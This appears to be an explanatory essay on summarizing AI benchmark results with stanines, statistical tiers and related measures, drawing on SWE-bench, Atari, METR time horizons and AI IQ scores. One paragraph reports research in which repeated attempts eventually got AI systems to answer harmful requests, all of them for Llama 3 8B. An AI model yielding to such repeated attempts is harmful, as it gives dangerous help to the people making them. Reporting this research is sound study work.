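| live-SWE + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 387 | 2 to 13 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 384 | 3 to 15 |
| EPAM AI/Run + Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | 384 | 3 to 15 |
| mini-SWE-agent + Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 384 | 3 to 16 |

Each tier is filled from the top of the ranking down, as long as the intervals of all its systems share at least one place. The first tier holds 13 systems, whose intervals all include sixth place. The fourteenth system's interval doesn't, so it starts a new tier. The full leaderboard has 15 tiers.

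Rank stanines would divide the first tier. Four percent of 173 is about seven, so the seven systems in the table would get a 9, and the other six in the tier would get an 8. The top band was too coarse for time horizons, but it is too fine here, because readers would see a one-band difference between systems whose order the data can't settle.

The size of the tier depends on how sure the tester wants to be. Wider intervals are more likely to overlap, so the leading tier grows:

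| Interval | Systems in the leading tier | Share of all 173 | Rank stanines it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 8% | 8 and 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 9% | 8 and 9 |
| 95% | 24 | 14% | 7, 8 and 9 |
| 99% | 29 | 17% | 7, 8 and 9 |

Problems from the same project may resemble one another, so Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which all of a project's problems shift together. The correction for first place hardly changed, but the leading tier fell to four systems, fewer than the seven in the top band. They treat this as a stress test because 12 projects are too few for a reliable answer, but it means that 13 is not a firm count of the systems that might be best.

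### Other benchmarks and other noise

The 14 benchmarks also cover customer service, following instructions and general chat. The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the leading tier had more than one model. The next table compares the number of models in five of these tiers with the number that would get a rank stanine of 9.

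| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Correction for first place | Models in the top band | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.9 | 7 | 13 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.9 | 3 | 19 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 0.5 | 8 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 |

Both LiveBench tests cover the same 81 models. The top band is much narrower than the leading tier on the 50-task test and wider than it on the 318-task test.

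Adding tasks reduces the winner's excess, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 problems to bring the excess for first place down to half a point.

Their method also treats each system's recorded results as fixed, but the same system can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation over 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used, so a reported gain of two or three points could be noise. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason et al. implies that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs, and a one-point gain about 36. Any leaderboard entry based on a single run is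 therefore less certain than its interval in the first table suggests.

### What a ceiling hides

Noise can produce different scores for equally capable systems. A test's maximum score can also hide real differences in capability, as the logistic curve behind latent-trait scores shows. The next table applies this curve, with a slope of 1, to a test of 500 equally hard problems.

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score | Problems solved out of 500 |
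|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 250 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 440 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 491 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 499 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 500 |

Each row is two units above the one before. The first step adds 190 problems and the last adds about one. If a few systems were far more capable than the rest, their scores would still cluster just below 100%, so the heavy tail would not show in the scores even before anyone converted them to stanines.

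A tester could in principle use the curve in reverse to estimate capability from scores, but near the top this would mostly magnify luck, because a single problem changes the estimate so much. Going from 498 solved problems to 499 raises the estimated capability by 0.7 units, whereas going from 250 to 251 raises it by 0.008. A perfect score gives no finite estimate.

Linear stanines can also make the top band impossible to reach on such tests. If the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 15 points, the top band starts at 106%, so even a perfect score gets an 8.

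Rank stanines fail differently because they can't separate tied models. The leaderboard for SvelteBench, a small coding benchmark, lists 246 models, and 31 of them score exactly 100%. The top stanine should hold 4% of the models, or about ten, but the scores give no basis for choosing ten of the 31, so all 31 must get the same stanine.

Four of those 31 models also have scores on a much harder test. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult programming tasks in large, unfamiliar projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 between 32% and 34%, though all four have 100% on SvelteBench. The two tests may require partly different skills, but that alone would not easily explain a gap of about 30 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the harder test, 67.3%, but ranks only 71st on SvelteBench, with 93.3%.

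The practical ceiling can be below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them, about 82, had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name the description never mentioned. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

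A system can exceed that limit, because it can pass a flawed test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems, which suggests that those problems were in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for these reasons. Resampling the problems can't correct this error, because a model that has seen many of the answers will do well on almost any sample.

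Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score that seems achievable. They measured how close the top five models' scores were on 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29. Older benchmarks and those with fewer test items tended to be more saturated, but keeping the test items private made no clear difference.

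They add that saturation can be a good sign. If a test is valid and covers everything a user needs, a group of models near 100% may have mastered the task. Giving them all a 9 is then reasonable, and a harder test would measure something the user doesn't need.

When the hidden differences matter, evidence other than the scores can reveal some of them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge compared pairs of records showing how models had correctly solved problems. The researchers used its verdicts to predict how well 16 models would do on harder problems. The squared error was about a fifth of that from using the saturated scores alone. But estimates based on older models were too low for the first reasoning models in early 2025, so the method may fail when a new model is unusually far ahead.

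### Statistical tiers or fixed bands?

Thorndike argued that coarse bands discourage people from interpreting small differences, which suits the top of SWE-bench Verified. A company choosing among the 13 leading systems could reasonably choose by price or speed. But a rank stanine covers a fixed share of the systems, whether the test has 50 tasks or 5,000. Statistical tiers get narrower as the evidence improves, and a clear leader can have a tier to itself, as on the pooled LiveBench test.

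Tiers also have sharp cutoffs. The systems in ninth and tenth place on SWE-bench Verified have rank intervals from 5 to 21, but their tier ends at rank 13. They may be at least as hard to tell apart from the fourteenth system as from the leaders.

Sharing a tier doesn't prove equal ability either. Xu and colleagues say their tiers represent unresolved rankings. The first and thirteenth systems could differ by an amount that matters to a user but that 500 problems can't reliably detect. Comparing them directly might even show a clear difference, because a tier requires only that the intervals share one place. With a small enough test, nearly every system would be in the first tier, mainly because the test had too few problems to separate them.

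Stanines are easier to produce than tiers because they require only the list of scores. Tiers require every system's result on every task, which many leaderboards don't publish. A rank stanine of 9 also means roughly the top 4% on any leaderboard without large ties, while the first tier can contain one model out of 81 or five out of seven.

Neither method shows how far ahead the leaders are. In Pigott's results, the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is not statistically significant, but the next model, Claude Fable 5.1, is about 17 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Tiers could put the two leaders together and Fable 5.1 below them, but the tiers would look the same if Fable 5.1 were twice as far behind.

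## One system's scores across many tasks: Atari games, repeated attempts and task domains

On SWE-bench Verified, a system either solves a problem or doesn't, so one problem can change its score by at most 0.2 percentage points. Some other test suites give each task an open-ended score, so a system can do so well on one task that its average mostly reflects that task. In that case, the heavy tail is in one system's scores across tasks.

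### Atari scores measured against a human player

The best-known example comes from old Atari video games, which researchers have used since the early 2010s to test whether one AI system can learn many different games. The full set has 57 games. Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them:

human-normalized score = (system − random) / (human − random).

The system's score, the random score and the human score all come from the same game, with random button-pressing set at 0% and the human player at 100%. In Assault, random play earns 222.4 points and the human earns 742.0. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero, a DeepMind system, earned 143,972. MuZero's normalized score is (143,972 − 222.4) / (742.0 − 222.4) = 276.65, or 27,665%.

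A few very high scores pull the mean far above the median. Across the first twelve games in alphabetical order, from Alien to Boxing, MuZero's mean is 6,135% and its median is 2,587%. Leaving out Assault lowers the mean to 4,178% but the median only to 2,430%.

In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) compared MuZero with their system on all 57 games. They also calculated a capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as 100% and any below 0% as 0%.

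| Human-normalized score, 57 games | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Capped mean | 89.9% | 100% |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 116.7% |
| Games above the human score | 51 | 57 |

MuZero is ahead on the mean and median, but it did no better than random play on Venture. Agent57 beat the human on every game. The capped mean reflects this difference because extra points on Assault can't make up for failing at Venture. Like the top band, the capped mean ignores how far a score exceeds a threshold, which suits a researcher who wants to know whether a system is competent at every task.

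Part of the tail comes from differences in how high each game's scores can go, rather than from differences in skill. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so the highest possible normalized score is about 108%. Assault allows normalized scores hundreds of times as high, so a system could play both games about as well as possible and still get very different scores.

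MuZero's relative standing also depends on the reference group. On Assault, it scored many times higher than the human but only a third higher than R2D2, an earlier AI system that scored 108,197, or about 20,780% of the human level. On Bank Heist, MuZero scored 171% of the human level, below both R2D2 and another system, Ape-X. Stanines calculated separately for each game, with AI systems as the reference group, would show these relative positions and remove the differences in how games award points.

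### Interquartile means and performance profiles

The median resists extreme scores, but a system could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean instead, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For MuZero's twelve games, that leaves the six scores from 1,452% to 10,273%, which average 3,666%.

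Agarwal and colleagues also wanted a summary that varied less between training runs. The same learning method can produce a good player on one run and a poor one on another, yet researchers often trained each system only three to five times. To measure the effect, the team trained five methods 100 times on each of 26 games in Atari 100k, a test that allows a system only two or three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs and recalculated the summaries.

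The expected median score of a method named SPR differed by 0.05 between sets of 3 runs and sets of 100, on a scale where the human scores 1. The interquartile mean differed by only 0.006. Even with five runs, the median was off by 0.03 on average, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival method. Much of an apparent advance could therefore come from the number of runs.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommended performance profiles, which keep far more of the information. A profile plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score. All twelve of MuZero's scores on these games exceed 100%, nine exceed 1,000% and four exceed 10,000%, so its curve is at 100%, 75% and 33% for those scores. The curve crosses 50% at the median, and the area under it equals the mean if no score is negative. One run among 130 can move the curve by at most 1/130 at any point, however high its score.

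The profiles of two systems can cross, and then no single number is enough to tell which system is better. For example, of two older methods, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above any given score from twice the human level upwards, but fewer above lower scores. A researcher might prefer IQN when interested in exceptional play and Rainbow when interested in avoiding failures.

The interquartile mean can also hide failures. MuZero scored below the human level on six of the 57 games, about 11%, and those scores would all be in the lowest quarter, which the calculation drops. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as the human level. That measure would fully count MuZero's failures.

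Evaluators have since adopted several of these ideas. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports the capped mean and the 5th percentile alongside the ordinary mean and median. Its system beat the human baseline on all 57 games after 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) still used the interquartile mean and performance profiles for Atari 100k, because very high scores on Breakout, Boxing and Krull would otherwise inflate the average.

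### Repeated attempts and problems that almost never yield

A heavy tail can also form at the low end, even when no task has an open-ended score. Suppose a language model may try a mathematics problem many times and gets credit if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k attempts fail is

(1 − p)^k.

The chance that all k attempts at a problem fail falls exponentially with k. With p = 0.5, one attempt fails half the time, and nine attempts all fail only 0.2% of the time. But when researchers averaged over many problems, they found much slower improvement. The negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law, a·k^(−b). When failures are rare, this logarithm is almost equal to the average failure rate.

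Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by the spread of p across problems. If the density of success rates is f(p), the average failure rate after k attempts is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1.

After many attempts, only problems with very small p still matter, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero the density has the form C·p^(b−1). Then

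F(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where the integral now runs from 0 to infinity and Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. The average therefore follows a power law although every individual problem follows an exponential. Roughly speaking, the problems still unsolved after k attempts are those with p below about 1/k, and the share of such problems shrinks only as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero.

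If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 50%, the same as when every problem had p = 0.5. But the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% of problems unsolved instead of 0.2%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on results from Pythia, a family of small open language models, using 128 mathematics problems with 10,000 attempts at each. The failure rate on individual problems fell exponentially, as expected. The exponent b for the average rose steadily with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. By the fitted curve, the largest model solves about 47% of the problems within 100 attempts and 87% within 10,000.

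They found the same pattern in attempts to trick AI systems into answering harmful requests, with exponents from 0.256 to 0.492. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which didn't follow a power law. Every harmful request worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average down. This exception supports the explanation, although those experiments retried each request only until it worked, so the attempts weren't fully independent samples.

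Even 10,000 attempts can't show whether a problem the model never solved has a success rate of one in a million or exactly zero. The difference matters for predictions because, if some problems are impossible for the model, the average failure rate will eventually level off at their share of all problems and stop following the power law.

If a tester counts attempts instead of successes, the low tail becomes a high tail. A problem with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average. When the density near zero has the form above, these averages have a Pareto tail with a = b. With b = 0.37, the mean of that distribution is infinite, so in any real set of problems the average number of attempts would depend mostly on the few hardest ones.

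Bands based on single-attempt success rates would hide this. Linear stanines would almost always put a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts in the same band as one it solves once in a million, because both rates are practically zero. But after 10,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly have solved the first problem and would have only a 1% chance of having solved the second.

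### Time horizons outside software

The unevenness across individual Atari games and mathematics problems also appears across kinds of work. METR's main time horizons cover mostly software tasks, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine other benchmarks from published results and separately estimated one for Tesla's self-driving software.

In mid-2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use, which means operating a computer through its screen by clicking and typing, so a model with a 100-minute horizon in software might have a horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes there. Computer use improved at a similar rate but was about two years behind. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

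These estimates are rough. Many benchmarks published only a total score, so METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Few had human completion times for every task. Some of the gap in computer use may also reflect poor tools, since the designers of the OSWorld benchmark traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The benchmarks leave out most of what people do at work, including nursing and management, so the full range is probably wider. On its current page, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

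For some tasks, length is the wrong measure of difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would look like a huge strength but mainly reflect that long videos weren't much harder than short ones. A question about a long video may need only a few moments of it, so METR left video out of its main comparison.

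More recent figures for cybersecurity come from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which uses a separate set of tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the task length at which leading models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Three months earlier, its estimate was 8 months. AISI cautions that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that they find hard.

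Stanines that rank a model against other AI systems could hide these gaps between domains. If every model is poor at computer use, the best one still gets a 9 for it, even with a horizon of two minutes. The same model might also get a 9 for software with a horizon of several hours, so its profile would look even across the two domains.

### How uneven is a system's ability?

Researchers call this mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jaggedness". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures it relative to human performance. The paper converts a model's score on each task into a z-score, using the human mean and standard deviation, and limits it to between −3 and 3 so that one superhuman score can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these limited z-scores across tasks, so it is zero if the model has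 the same limited z-score on every task.

They illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| | Mathematics, z-score | Visual puzzles, z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model looks less jagged because it improved far more on the puzzles. But the mathematics test has only 15 questions and Gemini 3 Pro already averaged 14.25, so a perfect score would raise its z-score only to 2.50. The test could show little further improvement in mathematics, which may make the newer model look less jagged than it is. The human scores also come from different groups, competition entrants for mathematics and a more general group for the puzzles. Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method.

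Linear stanines would give Gemini 2.5 Pro a 9 in mathematics and a 3 on the puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro a 9 and a 6. They would show the improvement on the puzzles but hide the smaller one in mathematics. Any limit can hide jaggedness in this way. With the limit set at 3, a model 3 standard deviations above people on one task and 50 above on another would have a jaggedness index of zero. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful level of human performance, such as the 99th percentile.

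Unevenness within a single benchmark can make its total misleading too. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into subdomains by grouping questions on which a model behaved similarly. Their measure, Harmony, gives each subdomain a weight that depends on its size and shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the overall average:

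weight = size × exp(−((subdomain accuracy − average accuracy) / b)²),

where b reflects the typical spread of the accuracies. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, they calculate how evenly the weights are spread, using entropy. The result runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that more of the benchmark resembles its average.

If a model scores 80%, 80%, 80% and 40% on a benchmark's four equal subdomains, its average is 70% and its Harmony is about 0.79. With scores of 80%, 80%, 60% and 60%, the average is still 70%, but Harmony is 1 because all four scores are equally far from the average. Harmony can therefore reveal a subdomain whose score is unusually far from the average, but it doesn't show how large the differences are.

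Uzunoğlu and colleagues found wide variation between benchmarks. When they removed questions that closely resembled others, accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Part of this difference may come from the method, since they removed more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony.

Models with nearly equal total scores can also have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared 15 open models on about 33,000 English questions drawn from many benchmarks. Pairs of models with overall accuracies within 5 percentage points of each other had a median overall difference of 1.24 points, but typically differed by 4.70 points within individual subjects. In 29.5% of all pairs, the model that scored higher in science scored lower in the art and sports category.

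### Averaging stanines over tasks

A tester who wants a single number could give a system a stanine on each task and average the stanines. This prevents a score like MuZero's on Assault from dominating the average, but it can also reverse the order of two systems. Suppose scores on each of five tasks are lognormally distributed with s = 1 and a median of 1. System A scores 100 on one task and 1 on the other four, and System B scores 2 on all five.

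A score of 1 is at the median and gets a rank stanine of 5. A score of 2 has a logarithm of 0.69, which puts it 0.69 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale, so it gets a 6. A score of 100 has a logarithm of 4.6, far above the 1.75 needed for a 9, so it gets a 9. System A's mean rank stanine is therefore (9 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 5.8, and System B's is 6.0.

| Summary of the five tasks | System A | System B |
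|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 20.8 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 2.5 | 2 |
| Median score | 1 | 2 |
| Mean rank stanine | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Mean linear stanine | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean is useful when the total of the scores matters. If the scores are earnings from five jobs, A earns $104 and B earns $10, so whoever collects the money should prefer A.

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, so doubling any one score has the same effect. A's best score is 6.6 doublings above the median, and B's five scores are each one doubling above it, so A is slightly ahead. A would fall behind if its best score were below 32. Changing the unit on one task multiplies both systems' geometric means by the same number, so their order stays the same. But a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and negative scores, as in Skiing, make it unusable.

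The median and the interquartile mean describe performance on a typical task. Both are higher for B, and would be even if A's best score were a million.

The mean rank stanine describes typical standing in the reference group. A higher score on A's best task raises the mean, but only until the score passes 5.75, the floor of the top band. A score of 6 on that task would give A the same mean of 5.8 as a score of 100. The mean is a reasonable choice if the tester wants an all-rounder or suspects that the 100 comes from an oddity in the scoring, but a poor one if a single outstanding ability could be very valuable or dangerous.

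Averaging also treats every step between stanines as equal, although the step from 8 to 9 has no fixed size. The linear version has the same problem. On the raw scale, a score of 1 falls in stanine 4 and a score of 2 in stanine 5, so both systems average exactly 5.

A mean of several stanines isn't a stanine. Most systems are above average on some tasks and below on others, so their means bunch around 5. If performance on the five tasks were unrelated, the standard deviation of the means would be about 1.96 / √5 = 0.88. B's mean of 6.0 would then be 1.14 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a stanine of 7. A's 5.8 would also get a 7. If instead each system kept its stanine across all five tasks, a mean of 6.0 would remain a 6. A tester therefore needs to know how the reference group's means are spread before interpreting a mean stanine.

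Publishing a separate stanine for each task avoids much of this trouble. The Army did this when it scored each recruit for three jobs. Readers can then see that A, with 9, 5, 5, 5 and 5, is a specialist and that B, with five 6s, isn't. Someone choosing a system for A's best task would still need the raw score, because the 9 doesn't show that A scored 17 times the minimum for the top band.

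## AI systems scored against human percentiles

A stanine can also compare an AI system with people, but the result depends heavily on which people. GPT-4's result on the US bar exam at first seemed to put it at the 90th percentile. A later analysis, which One Useful Thing describes, put it at the 69th percentile of all test-takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed. These percentiles correspond to rank stanines of 8, 6 and 5.

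Using people as the reference group also lets any number of AI systems get a 9, as long as each scores higher than about 96% of people. When a tester ranks the systems against each other, only about 4% of them can get a 9.

### Ten faculties, ten percentiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for comparing AI systems with people one ability at a time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

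A tester would give the AI system a range of tasks for each of ten faculties, then give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a large sample of people. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school degree. The system's cognitive profile is the percentage of the sample it outperforms in each faculty.

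So far the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests leave large gaps, especially in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academics to fill them.

A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would be doing something few people do. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. People's abilities tend to be correlated, but even if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be.

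Burnell and colleagues write that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample. They warn, though, that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, so they would want more scrutiny before drawing conclusions. A somewhat stronger test would require the system to equal or beat the best person in the sample on every faculty, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

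Stanines would hide most of these distinctions. A system at the 97th percentile on all ten faculties would get the same ten 9s as a system that outscored everyone on all of them.

An earlier DeepMind scale, from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), has more divisions near the top. It defines levels of AGI by the percentage of skilled adults a system outperforms. The table adds the floor of the top band for comparison. Its third column uses the usual IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

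| Threshold | Percentile of people | IQ at that percentile | Rank stanine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th | 100 | 5 |
| Expert | 90th | 119 | 8 |
| Floor of the top band | 96th | 126 | 9 |
| Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th | 135 | 9 |
| Superhuman | Above everyone | None | 9 |

A stanine of 9 covers the upper part of the Expert level and both levels above it. Lower down, the levels are coarser than stanines. The Competent level spans the 50th to the 90th percentile, a range that stanines divide at the 60th, 77th and 89th.

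The levels compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are fluent in English. This makes each level harder to reach than the same percentile of all adults. A general system must also reach the threshold on most tasks. The paper rated ChatGPT and similar systems below Competent overall as of September 2023, although they wrote short essays at that level.

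Like the top band, the Superhuman level has no upper limit. The paper puts two chess-playing programs, AlphaZero and Stockfish, at this level, so the label doesn't show which is stronger or by how much.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and doesn't calculate percentiles. It scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories. As with the capped mean for Atari games, extra skill in mathematics can't make up for a missing ability.

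### What 1,000 people can show

Suppose a tester follows the DeepMind plan with 1,000 people. On each faculty, the best 40 define the top band and the best ten define the top 1%. A system that beats all 1,000 gets the highest possible score. A far better system would get the same score, so the tester couldn't tell the two apart using this sample.

A system that beats everyone in a sample may still lose to some people in the population. If 0.3% of the population could outperform the system, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. In a country with 100 million eligible adults, 0.3% is 300,000 people. The next table gives this 95% upper limit on the share of people who could outperform the system for other sample sizes, along with the IQ that would put a person at the same point in the population.

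| People in the sample | People in the top band | Share of the population that might still outperform a system that beat them all | IQ at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3.0% | 128 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.30% | 141 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.03% | 151 |

Each tenfold increase in the sample raises the highest score a tester can establish by only about 10 to 13 IQ points. Assigning a stanine takes far fewer people. If a system beats all 74 people in a random sample, the tester can be 95% confident that it is in the top 4%, and can give it a 9 without an expensive study.

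The best score in a sample also depends heavily on who happens to be in it. In a normal population, the highest IQ among 1,000 people would fall between 140 and 161 in 95% of samples. Estimates of the 99th percentile from the same samples would usually fall between about 131 and 138. This variability makes the sample maximum a poor threshold, as Burnell and colleagues suggest.

The problem is much worse if human performance has a heavy tail. In the Pareto population with a = 1.5, the best of 1,000 scores would range from about 42 to 1,160, so a system scoring 500 could be far above everyone in one sample and well below the best person in another.

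### IQ scores for AI

The top band starts at an IQ of 100 + 1.75 × 15 = 126.25. Systems with reported IQs of 130 and 145 would therefore both fall in stanine 9, although about one person in 44 scores above 130 and only about one in 740 scores above 145.

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test AI this way in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*. They gave ten models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which psychologists give to people one at a time, and scored the models against people aged 25 to 29. The table shows four of the models, with linear stanines in brackets.

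| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (9) | 150 (9) | 50 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (9) | 150 (9) | 58 (1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (7) | 139 (9) | 50 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (9) | 145 (9) | 81 (2) |

These models are now old, and the best systems no longer share their weakness with pictures. Four of the ten models got the highest possible working-memory score, 150, and three of the six that took the picture tests got the lowest possible score, 50.

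Galatzer-Levy and colleagues could not calculate a full IQ because they saw no way to give a model the processing-speed tests and still compare it with people. They also had to convert spoken questions to text, which sometimes helped the models because the whole question stayed available while they answered. Repeating a list of digits, for example, tests memory much less when the list is still available than when a person has only heard it.

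Psychologists use short tests to judge general ability because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. A person with a verbal score of 136 can probably manage a picture puzzle, but that inference failed for GPT-4 Turbo. Its verbal score was 86 points above its perceptual score, a gap that only about 0.2% of people in the norm group had. For similar reasons, "Levels of AGI" recommends checking whether human psychological tests suit computing systems before using them as benchmarks.

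More recent scores come from TrackingAI, a site run by the journalist Maxim Lott. Every week it gives more than 30 models the Mensa Norway test, which has 35 picture puzzles, and averages each model's last seven results. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had solved all 35 puzzles seven times in a row, for a score of 151, according to the Chinese site NetEase (网易, *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 145, and all four models would fall in stanine 9.

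The score of 151 is less exact than it looks. The test gives people no score above 145, so TrackingAI extends the conversion by counting correct answers. One mistake lowers the score to 148, which on a normal curve changes the rarity from about one person in 3,000 to one in 1,500. These rarities are calculated from the shape of the curve, not from a count of people who solved all 35 puzzles. To confirm the one-in-3,000 figure directly with 95% confidence, a system would have to outscore about 9,000 randomly chosen people.

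Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* describes the online test as practice for its supervised test, and Mensa International offers the online test "for entertainment purposes only".

Models may also have seen the puzzles in training, because they are public. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that after OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 right in 2024, Lott wrote new puzzles and kept them offline, and o1 still led the other models. The next year, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3 scored 136 on the public test but only 116 on the offline one, which would lower its stanine from 9 to 7. Either leaked answers or harder offline puzzles could explain the gap.

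By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an offline score of 136 and Claude Fable 5 had 130, according to a report by Taiwan's ETtoday, *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Sol's offline score was nine points below its public score in September, but both fall in stanine 9. The coarse band helps here, since Sol gets the same stanine whether or not some answers leaked. ETtoday also notes that such scores are weak evidence of factual accuracy, tool use or planning over long tasks.

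Another site, AI IQ, estimates models' IQs without giving them an IQ test. It converts their results on 12 benchmarks into IQ points using curves its founder calibrated by hand, then averages four areas of reasoning (VentureBeat, 2026). In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 136, and four other models scored between 129 and 132. All five would fall in the same stanine, which seems reasonable because the small gaps between them depend so much on the curves.

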